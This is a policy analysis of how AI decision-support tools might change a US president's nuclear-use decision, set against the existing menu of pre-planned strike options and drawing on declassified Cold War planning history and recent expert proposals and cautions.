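# AI decision support in a nuclear crisis compared with a menu of pre-planned options

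## How a US president would decide on nuclear use today

AI decision support in a nuclear crisis is the use of software to gather, analyse or present information for a leader considering the use of nuclear weapons, or to propose what the leader might do, while a person makes the decision. Today a US president with only minutes to decide would choose from a menu of pre-planned options, which are nuclear strike plans that military staff worked out, checked and stored before the crisis. Some officials and analysts believe AI tools could quickly produce bespoke options instead, meaning courses of action built or substantially changed during the crisis to fit the situation. A course of action is one complete way of responding, military or not, and waiting counts as one. The same tools might estimate the casualties of each option and forecast the enemy's reply. Sceptics answer that leaders would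 trust the tools too much, or that the tools would fail in the kind of crisis they were bought for.

Decision-support software changes what the president knows and which choices are available, but unlike a machine with launch authority, it cannot start a nuclear strike by itself. Governments usually respond to the fear of machine launch with a "human in the loop" rule, which requires a person to take or approve a specified step. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a rule does little to protect against bad advice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired Air Force general Shanahan (2025) considers automated launch relatively easy to prohibit. He worries more about false confidence in the information that reaches leaders, some of which comes from tools that nobody thinks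 of as nuclear. For example, an analyst might use a large language model (an AI system trained on text that can answer questions, summarise and propose plans) to help assess a conventional war, and that assessment might later be used in nuclear planning without anyone noting where it came from.

Outsiders can learn more about the current US procedure for deciding on nuclear use than about any other country's. Congress commissions unclassified studies of it, congressional researchers publish primers, and retired commanders describe it in interviews. The strike plans and many operational details remain secret.

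### From first warning to authenticated order

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces this "sole authority" to a 1948 National Security Council paper. Military leaders advise the president and transmit the order, but neither they nor Congress can overrule it, according to a Congressional Research Service (CRS) paper on launch authority. Officers must refuse an unlawful order, but CRS expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

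The president also has to decide on nuclear use in unusual detail. In most military operations, a president sets objectives and leaves the means to commanders. For a nuclear strike, the president has to authorise one specific course of action, as *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) explains. The paper was written for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that works for the Pentagon. This requirement helps to explain why it matters so much how options are presented to a single person who may have spent very little time on the subject.

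Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment through which a leader receives warning and advice, and can order or stop nuclear use. In the United States, it includes about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

Suppose an adversary fires ballistic missiles. US satellites with infrared sensors pick up the heat of the rocket plumes almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send it to three places:

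- North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, a joint US-Canadian warning organisation
- Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which is responsible for US nuclear forces
- the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon, which would later send out any launch order

Warning crews at NORAD and STRATCOM then tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. Tactical warning is sensor evidence that an attack has started or is about to start.

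A full assessment requires warning from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared satellites and radar. This rule, called "dual phenomenology", exists because whatever fools a heat sensor is unlikely to fool a radar at the same moment. The radars are in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. Knight-Boyle estimates that they would first detect a long-range missile about ten minutes after launch, depending on where it came from. Until then, the warning rests on the satellites and any available intelligence. The rule governs the analysts' assessment but not the president, who, Knight-Boyle warns, could order a launch before any radar data arrives.

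Human analysts also check the data, asking how large the apparent attack is and whether it makes sense given the international situation, and a conference call adds other sources of information. General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, described to Knight-Boyle a process that starts at lower levels and brings in more senior people as the warning continues to look credible. Many calls end without involving the president. In a massive surprise attack, though, the STRATCOM commander or the officer in charge of the Pentagon centre would probably bring the president in immediately.

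Two conferences can follow. In the emergency conference, advisers describe the threat and discuss how to respond. If the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the Pentagon centre opens a nuclear decision conference to select, communicate and authenticate an order. The STRATCOM commander would probably brief the president on the options. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff may be on the line or out of reach. The president does not have to seek or follow their advice.

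In 2019 Chambers and colleagues expected this briefing to arrive by voice or video in the most hurried cases. They compared it unfavourably with the graphics that presidents get during other emergencies, such as hurricane models. By then the Air Force was leading work on a visual decision-support tool, after a Pentagon requirements board approved the outline in early 2018. AI should therefore be judged largely against a group of people talking, at least if the process is still as the IDA authors found it.

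A military aide who stays near the president carries the "football", a briefcase of about 40 pounds that holds communications equipment and the "black book" of pre-planned options. The president can pick one of these options, wait, or ask STRATCOM for something else. If there is time, staff respond to such a request through adaptive planning, in which they change existing plans or make new ones during the crisis.

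To give an order, the president reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves only that the speaker is the president, although popular accounts often describe it as the code that fires the weapons. The Pentagon centre then turns the order into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long, that contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews compare the message with codes from their own safes. Five two-person crews watch over each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and if two of the five crews turn their keys, the missiles launch and nobody can recall them.

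### The published timeline

The public figures come from several places, and none is an official stopwatch reading of the whole chain.

| Step | Published time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Flight of a missile from Russian territory | About 30 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
| Flight of a missile from a submarine near the US coast | About half that | Congressional Research Service |
| Satellites detect the launch | Almost at once | Knight-Boyle |
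| Radars detect a long-range missile | About 10 minutes after launch | Knight-Boyle |
| President absorbs the information, reviews options and decides | Less than 10 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
| Pentagon centre sends the order | About 1 minute | Knight-Boyle |
| US land-based missiles fire | As little as 2 minutes after crews receive the order | Knight-Boyle |
| US submarine missiles are ready to fire | About 15 minutes after crews receive the order | Knight-Boyle |

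Sending the order and firing the land-based missiles takes at least three minutes, which leaves at most 27 of the 30 minutes for detection, assessment, the call, the briefing and the decision. Radar confirmation comes about ten minutes into that period. For a missile from a nearby submarine, the same calculation leaves about 12 minutes from launch to decision.

How long the president would have to decide is less certain than the frequent repetition of "ten minutes" suggests. The Congressional Research Service attributes its figure of less than ten minutes to "some analysts". Knight-Boyle cites the Congressional Research Service for the same number, so the two count as one estimate. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have six minutes. Chambers and colleagues, who interviewed former STRATCOM commanders, refer only to a limited number of minutes in their unclassified text. The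 actual time would vary with where the missile was launched, how long it took to contact the president and how long the briefing lasted.

The short deadline applies only to launch under attack, which means firing land-based missiles after warning of an incoming strike and before it lands. Knight-Boyle describes the ten minutes as the time before the ability to respond at all is at risk. That seems too strong as a general statement, because submarines on patrol are very hard to find and bombers can leave their bases if warning comes early enough. Only the silo missiles can neither hide nor move. Her wording fits better if the attack is also aimed at the president or at the communications that carry the order, since a leader who cannot reach the surviving submarines can make little use of them.

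These numbers depend on distance, so they do not apply to nuclear states that share a border, such as India and Pakistan. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) quotes the US intelligence community's view that relations between the two remain a risk for nuclear conflict. A missile between them would travel a much shorter distance than one from Russia to the United States. Their procedures also differ. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, report that both countries place nuclear decisions under collective bodies led by their prime ministers and keep command centres close to the seat of government. In a sudden attack, more people might therefore have less time to discuss a response, and one strike might hit both the leaders and the command post.

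### Why the process is not a straight line

Congress asked for the IDA study in its defence authorisation act for 2019 because it was concerned that a president might have too little time to decide well. The study drew on 33 interviews, a workshop and two table-top exercises. It acknowledges that many of its conclusions are subjective, and it favours keeping the ability to strike promptly. Both points matter when weighing its findings, but its description of the process is still the most careful one publicly available.

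They divide it into three phases:

1. **Situation assessment.** Working out what has happened. Besides missile warning, this takes in intelligence, the state of US forces and reports from commanders in the field.
2. **Course-of-action development and evaluation.** Producing possible responses, nuclear and otherwise, and weighing them with advisers.
3. **Direction of the force.** Getting an authenticated order from the president to the crews.

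Chambers and colleagues argue that people move back and forth between the first two phases, because a better understanding of the situation changes which responses fit it. With more time, they can do this repeatedly. The third phase may never come. Even after warning of a large attack on the United States, a launch order is possible but not the default. In the familiar picture, which Chambers and colleagues reject, people go through the phases once, in order, and end with a launch.

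Because the process is a loop, a faster tool is more valuable for revising the options when the picture changes, and showing the president what changed, than for reaching the end sooner. Saltini and colleagues describe decision-support systems in a similar way: they combine sensor data, intelligence reports and communications into one picture that commanders can use to weigh the risks and benefits of different responses. That work falls in the first two phases, whereas a machine with launch authority would take over the decision that opens the third.

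### Windows of minutes, and windows of hours or days

A decision window is the time in which a leader can still choose a given option. The IDA paper distinguishes "highly constrained" windows, which last minutes, from "constrained" ones, which last hours or a few days. It identifies three circumstances in which the United States might want to use nuclear weapons promptly.

A US president would most likely face this decision in a regional war in which an adversary had already used a nuclear weapon against the United States or an ally. The president might then order a nuclear strike to restore deterrence, that is, to persuade the adversary not to use nuclear weapons again. The risk of a second enemy strike, a worsening battlefield, and the possibility that allies' support would weaken would all create pressure to act within hours or days. There would be no fixed deadline after which the president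 could no longer order a strike. The president could also respond with conventional forces or without force.

A second possibility is an attack on the adversary's nuclear weapons before it can use them, which strategists call damage limitation. The IDA paper describes this as most plausible against a country with a modest arsenal, such as North Korea, since Russia and China would probably still have enough weapons to retaliate. If sensors or intelligence clearly showed preparations for a launch, the United States might have minutes or hours to strike first. More often the evidence would be ambiguous, and nobody would know how much time was left.

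In the remaining circumstance, the one in most popular accounts, the president would use US weapons before an incoming strike destroyed them or disabled the command system. Chambers and colleagues call this the most dangerous circumstance and the least likely. If the enemy aimed at only a few silos, hundreds of land-based missiles would remain, along with the submarines, and the president would have little reason to hurry. Only a massive strike with a good chance of success would force a choice within minutes. Successive administrations have kept the option of launching under attack, but their policy has been not to rely on it.

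This ranking is expert judgment, with no probabilities attached. The authors expect that a president with only minutes would draw on the pre-planned options, while one with hours or days would ask commanders to adapt them. If the ranking is roughly right, software that builds options might be useful mainly in these slower crises, which look rather different from a thirty-minute missile flight.

### Two ways to get it wrong

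Haste can lead to a strike that should not have happened or, in the extreme case, a launch against Russia in response to a false alarm. In 1979, human error put a test scenario simulating a Soviet attack into the US missile warning system. In 1980, a faulty computer chip caused the system to falsely display a Soviet attack.

Both errors arose in the computers between the sensors and the people who read the results, not from a satellite or radar mistaking something else for a missile. AI software that combines and summarises warning data would sit in much the same place. People would still need to check its output against the separate sensor feeds, which would be harder if the president saw only the summary.

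People caught both errors. Chambers and colleagues report that staff correctly identified every past false missile warning before it became a presidential decision, and they judge the chance of a massive launch in response to a false warning to be extremely low. But critics, as summarised by the Congressional Research Service, argue that if a president had launched in response to one of the Cold War warnings within the thirty minutes, the result would have been global nuclear war. Defenders of prompt launch reply that a president can always wait, and that advisers would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack.

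The record supports some confidence in the checks, but it is weaker evidence of how they would work during a war. One check is the analyst's judgment of whether an attack is plausible, which it would be during a conflict with Russia. According to the IDA paper, fighting or cyber attacks may also have damaged some of the warning sensors by then.

They see greater danger in a subtler error, in which leaders facing a real attack misread what the enemy meant by it or misjudge what their own strike will do. A president might order a small strike, believing it will restore deterrence and cause little collateral damage (death and destruction beyond the target). The strike might instead kill many civilians and provoke a larger nuclear attack. Checking that the missiles are real does not prevent this. To help, better casualty estimates and better forecasts of the enemy's reply would have to make this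 error less likely.

Time pressure can also lead a president to make the opposite mistake and not strike when a strike would have helped. Chambers and colleagues imagine a case in which an adversary appears to be preparing further nuclear attacks. The president has too little time to become confident in the intelligence or in the proposed strike on the enemy's launchers, so he or she holds back, and the attacks come. Critics of launch under attack seldom discuss this case. It makes a decision aid harder to evaluate, because a tool that makes a president more willing to act on a warning lowers the risk of waiting too long but raises the risk of acting on a false warning.

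## What the menu of pre-planned options contains and why it is prepared in advance

The options in the president's "black book" come from a much larger body of planning. According to Chambers and colleagues, STRATCOM keeps a family of nuclear plans that differ in objective, timeframe and many other respects, and its staff revise them routinely. Published US guidance also requires every peacetime plan to leave room for adjusting the strike to the crisis.

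The current plans are secret. Much of the public record on what such a menu looks like and how officials put it together consists of declassified documents from the 1960s to 1980.

### Large strikes, small strikes and no strike

Defence secretary Harold Brown described the menu of his day to President Carter in a 1977 report, which reached Carter with Brzezinski's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. It had four classes of option:

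- **Major attack options** were massive attacks on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. They covered military forces, national leaders and the industry needed for recovery after a war.
- **Selected attack options** were subsets of the major ones, aimed at particular military targets. They were smaller but still generally large.
- **Limited nuclear options** were small strikes on fixed targets.
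- **Regional nuclear options** used weapons already in a region against advancing enemy forces and their supplies.

The government has not said whether today's plans keep these classes. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), a Washington research group, argues that every administration since the 1970s has kept the basic framework behind them.

The options a president can order also depend on the time available. Chambers and colleagues note that only land-based missiles and submarines on patrol can strike at very short notice, because crews need time to get bombers and fighter-bombers ready. A bomber strike could therefore be among the pre-planned options but be of no use to a president who has only ten minutes.

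Planners use the word "withhold" for an instruction to spare certain targets while the rest of an attack goes ahead. Burr (2005), in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, a collection of declassified documents, gives examples from the Nixon years. A president could spare the command centres in Moscow and Beijing to keep a line of communication open, or leave out whole countries, such as Poland or Romania, if they had stayed out of the war.

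A president can also decline to strike, and Chambers and colleagues advise against any conference procedure that would press for a decision. It is not publicly known whether the black book lists "wait" alongside the strikes. This might matter, since how a short list is drawn up can influence what people choose from it.

There is slightly more evidence about how officials would explain the options aloud. By 2019, staff had rewritten the scripts for the emergency conferences to sound more like a conversation and less like an interrogation. They had also broadened the training scenarios, which had concentrated on an all-out attack. Chambers and colleagues still saw a gap between the language of military advice and that of an elected official, and found that most senior people likely to join such a call had little experience of the process.

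### From one war plan to many options

The US nuclear war plan of the early 1960s, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), began as a single massive strike on the Soviet Union and its allies. Under President Kennedy it became a set of five options. Burr gives approximate figures for them as they stood in 1971:

| Option | Targets | Weapons | Installations hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive | Nuclear forces outside cities, and top command centres | 3,200 | 1,700 |
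| Pre-emptive | The same, plus conventional forces outside cities | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Pre-emptive | All of these, plus nuclear forces in cities and most urban industry | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory | All of these, plus nuclear forces in cities and most urban industry | 4,000 | 6,400 |
| Retaliatory | Nuclear and conventional forces outside cities, and top command centres | 3,200 | 2,100 |

A president therefore had five choices, but the largest used less than a third more weapons than the smallest. The Office of the Historian's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169* gives a lower figure from 1973 for the smallest option in then-recent versions of the plan, 2,500 warheads, which would still have been an enormous attack.

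Richard Nixon heard his first briefing on the plan a week after taking office in 1969. He and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, thought no enemy would believe a threat to carry out the attacks in it, and that its options were useless in a crisis in Europe, the Middle East or Asia. A few months later Nixon took part in an exercise aboard the airborne command post. Nixon's chief of staff wrote in his diary that it was "pretty scary" and that Nixon asked many questions about the expected deaths.

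Kissinger spent the next several years asking for smaller options, with little result at first. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the plan was fine and that changing it would weaken it. A Pentagon study from the same period found that the United States could carry out a pre-planned attack, but that its command centres were neither survivable nor capable enough to run a limited nuclear war.

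By 1973 the working group had a fuller argument for change. The Soviet Union could now answer a massive strike with one of its own, so threatening such a strike was credible only as a response to a massive attack. The group thought a small strike might end a war early by convincing the enemy that continuing would do it too much harm, while leaving its leaders time to reconsider. It admitted that nobody could guarantee this. It tried to start from specific crises in which a president might want a limited strike, rather than produce "an undirected menu of options".

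Nixon adopted the policy in January 1974 in the directive NSDM-242. In the memorandum proposing it, printed in the documentary volume *National Security Policy*, Kissinger told him that no president had ever given guidance on how to plan for a nuclear conflict. The Joint Chiefs had written the only national options, at a time when the United States had massive nuclear superiority. James Schlesinger, then defence secretary, publicly argued for options "other than suicide or surrender" that March, in a report excerpted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (2006).

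The Pentagon's guidance to planners followed in April. According to Burr, it was detailed about the large options and vague about the limited ones, perhaps because plausible limited strikes were hard to devise. The first war plan written under the new policy took effect in early 1976.

The new policy widened the choice less than the four classes suggest. In the large options, planners aimed at the enemy's political, economic and military power instead of at population and industry as such. Brown reported to Carter that this lowered the expected number of Soviet deaths by only about two percent, since the new targets were mostly in the same places as the people. The limited options did add to the choice, although the general in charge of US strategic bombers and missiles had doubted in 1973 that the Soviets would regard an attack with more than a few missiles as limited. The number of options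 on a menu is therefore a poor measure of how much choice a president has, whether officers or software wrote them.

### The call for planning at short notice

Carter's directive on nuclear targeting, PD-59, replaced NSDM-242 in 1980. In *Nuclear Employment PD*, White House aides Odom and Welch (1980) sent the final draft to Brzezinski that May. The draft kept the pre-planned options and extended them to lesser contingencies, including attacks on Cuba, Vietnam and North Korea. It also required planning for launching land-based missiles on warning of an attack, while stating that the United States would not rely on doing so.

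The draft also set a goal very close to what supporters of AI tools want today. Where no prepared option suited the circumstances, staff were to design a new plan on short notice, using the latest intelligence and combining long-range nuclear weapons, regional nuclear weapons and conventional forces. This would take three things:

- planning staff at every command that had nuclear forces
- more staff in Washington to coordinate the commands
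- intelligence that could locate moving targets and assess damage quickly

The draft also called for at least two exercises a year involving the president or the defence secretary. Brzezinski wrote in his covering note to Carter that part of the purpose was to convince the Soviets and US allies that the United States would not freeze in a crisis "between cataclysmic options and capitulation".

The idea of bespoke nuclear options is more than forty years old, and its first supporters expected people to produce them. Interest in them has since grown as the number of possible opponents has increased. A panel discussion published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) covered US guidance from 2020, which asks planners to deter a wider range of nuclear scenarios than they did when the United States had only one nuclear peer. The panel concluded that limited, graduated and flexible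 options had become more valuable.

### How long the planning takes

The 1970s figures for major changes to the plan are all around two years. In 1973, the working group estimated about 24 months for the detailed planning that matches weapons to objectives. That August, the director of the Joint Staff told Kissinger that expanding the options would take up to two years, which he said was partly because it was difficult to work out which targets had to be destroyed to do the most damage. The work took about two years, from the directive of January 1974 to the new plan of early 1976. Brown expected any further major change to take two years or more, though staff could make limited changes faster.

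Rewriting the whole national war plan took these two years, so they should not be compared with the minutes or hours that a computer might need to produce an option. Brown noted that a major change also meant new command procedures, training and intelligence requirements. Faster software for matching weapons to targets would shorten only part of that work.

A single limited option should take much less time. The working group expected planners to build such options quickly by reusing some of the weapon and target combinations in the large plans, but it gave no number of hours. The draft of PD-59 specifies only "short notice", and the unclassified version of the 2019 study by Chambers and colleagues is no more precise. Without such a figure, outsiders cannot say how much time an AI planner would save.

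The evidence is better on where human planning is slow. Chambers and colleagues report that the regional commands, which would run the conventional war, have strong planning staffs but are less ready than STRATCOM to prepare courses of action involving nuclear weapons. These commands have not prioritized combined nuclear and conventional planning since the Cold War. Some had begun to join STRATCOM's exercises by 2019, but Chambers and colleagues still expected adaptive planning under time pressure to be difficult.

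Part of the delay would come from getting separate headquarters to agree on one plan. As early as 1977, Brown told Carter that nobody had yet worked out an acceptable way for the president and the planners to interact during a fast-moving nuclear crisis. Brzezinski added that the exercises NSDM-242 called for had never taken place. Software might help several headquarters work from the same draft, but they would still need to practice using it together.

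### What preparation buys

A nuclear strike has to be carefully coordinated. One warhead's explosion can destroy another that arrives too soon after it, so planners have to space out the arrivals. Bombers may need tankers to refuel them on the way. Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky (2022), in *Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, conclude that planning ahead helps to ensure that the available forces can reach their targets in wartime. They add that even a country expecting to plan at short notice may need some advance planning to learn which short-notice operations are possible.

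Preparation also allows a short launch message, because the message only has to name an existing plan. With a new option, staff would first have to send the targets to the forces that would strike them. The 1973 working group saw this problem and wanted a reserve of weapons for limited strikes, with target data stored in advance and procedures for changing targets quickly.

Another reason Brown gave Carter for planning in advance was that it provides a solid basis for estimating deaths, damage and risks. Staff have time to calculate these and argue about them. If they wrote an option during the crisis, they would have to make the estimates at the same time.

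Legal review is also easier long before anyone orders a strike. If a lawyer objects to a target in peacetime, planners can change it or drop the option, but an objection during a crisis may come while the president is waiting. The Pentagon's 1974 *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* had guidelines on categories of target that were off limits, which is one way to settle such questions early. A bespoke option drawn up during the crisis could follow the same rules, but someone would still have to check it then.

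Planning in peacetime also gives officials time to dissent. In December 1973, several State Department planners warned Kissinger in a paper that his new policy could weaken deterrence and make leaders overconfident about using nuclear escalation in many kinds of crisis. Kissinger wrote on the paper that it was good, "though I disagree with much of it". The objection failed, but he read and answered it before the policy took effect.

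Preparing options in advance also gives presidents time to consider them. Kissinger wanted options that a president could absorb before a crisis began. The draft of PD-59 required staff to send any new pre-planned option to the president for approval, which would give the president a chance to reject it in calm conditions. The president might get to review an option produced during a crisis only once.

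### What it costs

A menu can easily outlast the conditions planners wrote it for. According to Burr, the war plan of the early 1960s remained the model for later plans until the mid-1970s. During that time the Soviet Union built a nuclear force that could survive an American first strike, and the original options made less and less sense.

Errors in the calculations can also persist. The damage criteria in the 1974 guidance counted blast damage but ignored fire, although nuclear explosions over cities typically start fires. A president who saw only a summary of an option would have had no reason to suspect the omission. Software that built new options from the stored ones could repeat the error.

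Another drawback is that officers make many of the important choices long before the president sees the result. Before NSDM-242, they did so without any presidential guidance on how to plan for nuclear war. Even a determined outsider could struggle to learn what they had decided. When Kissinger visited Strategic Air Command in 1970 to study the war plan, the head of the command later reported that the briefers had deliberately left out certain aspects.

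The most serious drawback concerns the political purpose of a strike. Brown reported that planners knew how to judge whether a limited strike would work militarily, but had no good way to judge whether it would help to end a war, because that depended on subjective factors that people might not understand until the crisis was under way. The limited options therefore emphasised military usefulness, even though their whole purpose was to influence the enemy's leaders.

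This is the best argument in the historical record for building options during a crisis, when a president knows more about what the enemy wants and what the United States is trying to achieve. But it also shows that speed alone would not have solved the planners' problem, because they lacked a clear statement of the political aim and a way to test an option against it. The Pentagon tried to address this with war games set in the Middle East and north-east Asia. Most participants found them useful, but Brown still thought that officials needed to better understand how to connect political aims to military plans.

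### A menu with planners behind it

Comparing AI with a fixed menu is fair only when the president has only minutes to decide and would use the pre-planned options unchanged. An option that software produced in those minutes would not have gone through most of the checks that the pre-planned options have.

In a slower regional crisis, STRATCOM and the regional commands could revise an option to fit the president's instructions, and the National Security Council could consider it alongside diplomatic, economic and conventional military responses. An AI tool would therefore have to improve on the work of experienced planners who start with a workable plan. It could cut the time they need or find a good option they would have missed.

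Some of that improvement may not need AI. Chambers and colleagues propose a handbook for crises with nuclear-armed opponents, which officials would write in peacetime and open at the start of a conflict. It would cover each opponent's weapons and nuclear strategy, how a war might turn nuclear, the decisions a president might face, and the information each decision would require. Officials would do much of the thinking early while leaving the choice of strike open. A planning tool that compared well with the old black book might look less impressive when compared with a staff that had prepared this way.

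## What AI support is proposed, who favours it and what the rules allow

Supporters of AI in nuclear planning suggest using it to sort intelligence and report which US forces are ready, which would leave human planners to design the options. It could also keep target lists current during a war, rank the options, or forecast how the enemy would respond to each. Few people in the American debate object to software that sorts data, and very few want it to order a strike, so most of the argument is about ranking and forecasting.

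### Options in minutes instead of hours

Military officials talk mostly about saving time. In November 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM commander, said that if a president told him what he wanted done, he would much rather come back in a couple of minutes with some options than have to come back "in a couple of hours" with a way to do it. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) quotes these remarks alongside others by Air Force and Space Force officers.

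Cotton's two hours is closer to an estimate of the time needed to build one new option than anything in the 1970s documents or the IDA study, but he was illustrating a point at a think-tank event, not reporting a measurement. If he was roughly right, staff can already build a new option well within the hours or days that most regional crises would allow, and faster software would mainly give them time for more revisions. If a president had only ten minutes to decide, two hours would be too long, but an option built in two minutes might arrive in time.

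The tasks Cotton described for the software were narrower. He wanted it to process surveillance and reconnaissance reports faster and show him the status of his own forces. He denied wanting anything like the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*. The tasks he named would give planners information, but people would still have to design the option and get several headquarters to agree on it. Planning time would fall from hours to minutes only if gathering data now takes most of that time, or if the software did more of the planning than Cotton said.

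Major General Ty Neuman, head of plans at Air Force Global Strike Command, told a conference in March 2025 that speed was probably AI's most important benefit, because future systems will produce so much data. He also wanted software to choose the fastest and safest route for a launch order through a damaged communications network. This would not affect which option the president picked.

Neuman also warned that AI is only as good as its data, and that if someone had corrupted the data, the output would not show it. He therefore wanted a person in the loop to check the data. That person would struggle to do so, however, because Neuman's argument for AI was that there will be more data than people can handle.

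### Better options, and forecasts of the reply

Some supporters expect AI to produce better options as well as faster ones. Pranay Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control at the National Security Council under Biden, argued this in *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk podcast discussion. He now works at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, but was speaking for himself.

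Vaddi thinks an advanced model might combine reports about the enemy with reports about US forces some minutes faster than staff can, and perhaps more accurately. He also thinks software could help shorten the target list. By the time a president considers an option, conventional strikes may have destroyed some of its targets, and an explosion at one site may have wrecked the site next to it. Other targets may no longer matter to the president's aims. Software that tracked these changes could recommend leaving such targets out, giving the president a smaller strike that served the same purpose.

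Vaddi gives the example of a mobile missile launcher hidden in a forest. If the intelligence is slightly old, planners may need two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of hitting the launcher. A conventional drone already circling nearby might destroy it instead. He suggests that using conventional weapons in such cases could eventually let the United States manage with fewer nuclear ones.

An analyst can check whether a target has been destroyed, and so can be removed, by looking at pictures of the site. A claim that a target no longer serves the president's political aim is much harder to check. Brown's planners in 1977 had no good method for judging that, and Vaddi does not offer one. The confused, minute-by-minute targeting he describes would also take place during a general nuclear war, after the decision that most people worry about. Vaddi himself wondered whether this much precision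 would still matter by then.

Vaddi regards nuclear use as a political decision that should draw on the president's own experience and feelings. If it were only a matter of calculation, he said, the government could have fed the war plan into a computer long ago, without AI. He is more relaxed about using AI to prepare for crises. He and his fellow guest Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on US-Russian nuclear arms control, had spent a lot of time in government writing crisis playbooks, and he thought AI might produce a reasonable first draft for people to rework. Officials would have weeks to correct such a draft, much as they would with the crisis handbook proposed in the IDA paper.

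Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation in Washington, proposes an AI model of Chinese decision-making in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Planners would enter a possible US strike, and the model would return a probability for each Chinese response. It would use profiles of individual leaders, China's assumed objectives, the forces on each side and how much each side believes it has at stake.

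To illustrate, Peters supposes that the United States destroys a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. His imaginary model gives these chances:

- 68 percent that China attacks US bases in Guam and Japan with large conventional forces
- 20 percent that it does nothing
- 10 percent that it destroys the base in Guam with a nuclear weapon
- 2 percent that it uses a nuclear weapon against Hawaii

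In another of his scenarios, China has used a nuclear weapon first and the president wants to respond without widening the war. The commander gives the model several strike options, and it estimates which is most likely to end the war and which is most likely to provoke a full-scale nuclear response. The commander treats the result as one input among others.

A reliable tool of this kind would fill the gap that Brown described to Carter by testing whether an option would serve its political purpose. The commander would still face a hard choice if the strike most likely to end the war was also most likely to widen it. The decision would also depend heavily on small differences in the estimated probabilities. The Hainan forecast implies a 12 percent chance of a nuclear reply to a conventional attack, and a president might approve the attack at 2 percent and refuse it at 30.

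Peters concludes that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it can predict an adversary's reactions better than people can. He does not present evidence that it can, and there have been no nuclear wars between major powers to test such a model against. People would also have to give the model assumptions about China's aims and stakes, which are among the things leaders are most likely to misjudge in a crisis.

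### The case for caution

In 2025 the security scholar Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, set out a way to sort more dangerous uses of AI from less dangerous ones. He considers a use less risky if:

- mistakes would have minor consequences
- companies are already developing something similar for civilian purposes
- people have enough time to review the output
- they can compare the output with a known right answer
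- the rest of the system keeps working if the AI fails
- there is a way to limit the damage from the worst failures

Lin thinks a use makes more sense the more of these conditions it meets, but he does not turn them into a score because they measure different things. Predictive maintenance, in which software forecasts when a part will fail, does well against them. People have time to review targets chosen before a conflict, but not those chosen in real time. Lin gives recommending courses of action as an example both of work where mistakes could be very serious and of work that is hard to check because it depends on judgment. Even so, he includes "providing options to commanders" among the uses that might be worth the risk.

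The proposals above perform quite differently on this test. A tool that reports the status of US forces does fairly well, since staff can check it and could go back to telephoning the bases if it failed. Staff cannot check the accuracy of Peters's forecasts until the enemy has replied. Any tool that advises a president who has only minutes to decide also does badly on the last condition, because nobody can recall a missile after launch. The only protection left is for someone to notice the mistake before the order goes out.

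Lin applies similar reasoning to the false alarm of 1979, when a test scenario entered the live warning system. He argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic exercise tape contains the data a real attack would produce. Someone had to look outside that data to see the mistake. His argument is convincing for software that receives only the contaminated data. Software connected directly to each radar and satellite might have shown that they were detecting nothing, so the danger depends partly on where engineers connect it.

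The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a one-day workshop held in February 2025 with 30 people from government, universities and research groups. Having enough time to check AI results was also a main concern there. The presenters worried more about results meant for a rapid decision that nobody could validate than about results that people can validate without time pressure. Participants put planning, targeting and decision support among the higher-risk uses. Some liked the idea that AI could give leaders more time, but others feared that quick analysis would push leaders into deciding sooner. Some also supported the idea that AI could correct human biases by presenting a more balanced set of facts.

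The workshop collected opinions and ran no experiments, and its funder, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on the dangers of AI. The workshop's most useful contribution may be the participants' complaint that, as far as they knew, the US government had no agreed guidance or measures for judging a proposed nuclear use of AI. They said it also had no way to compare such a proposal with changes that need no AI, such as a different nuclear doctrine, which might give a president as much extra time at less risk.

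Jack Higgins (2025) takes an intermediate position in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, published on the blog of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that favours arms reductions. He accepts that AI could help with early warning, but wants it to give leaders more time to decide rather than rush them. He recommends that leaders always have independent sources for checking the software's conclusions, and that warning systems still work without AI. He also suggests running several algorithms trained on different data. This resembles the existing rule that warning must come from two kinds of sensor, but it would offer less protection if the datasets all contained the same mistake.

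In a later post for the same centre, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Rana Agahi (2026) argues that software may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the understanding of politics and military context needed to judge whether the launch is a real threat.

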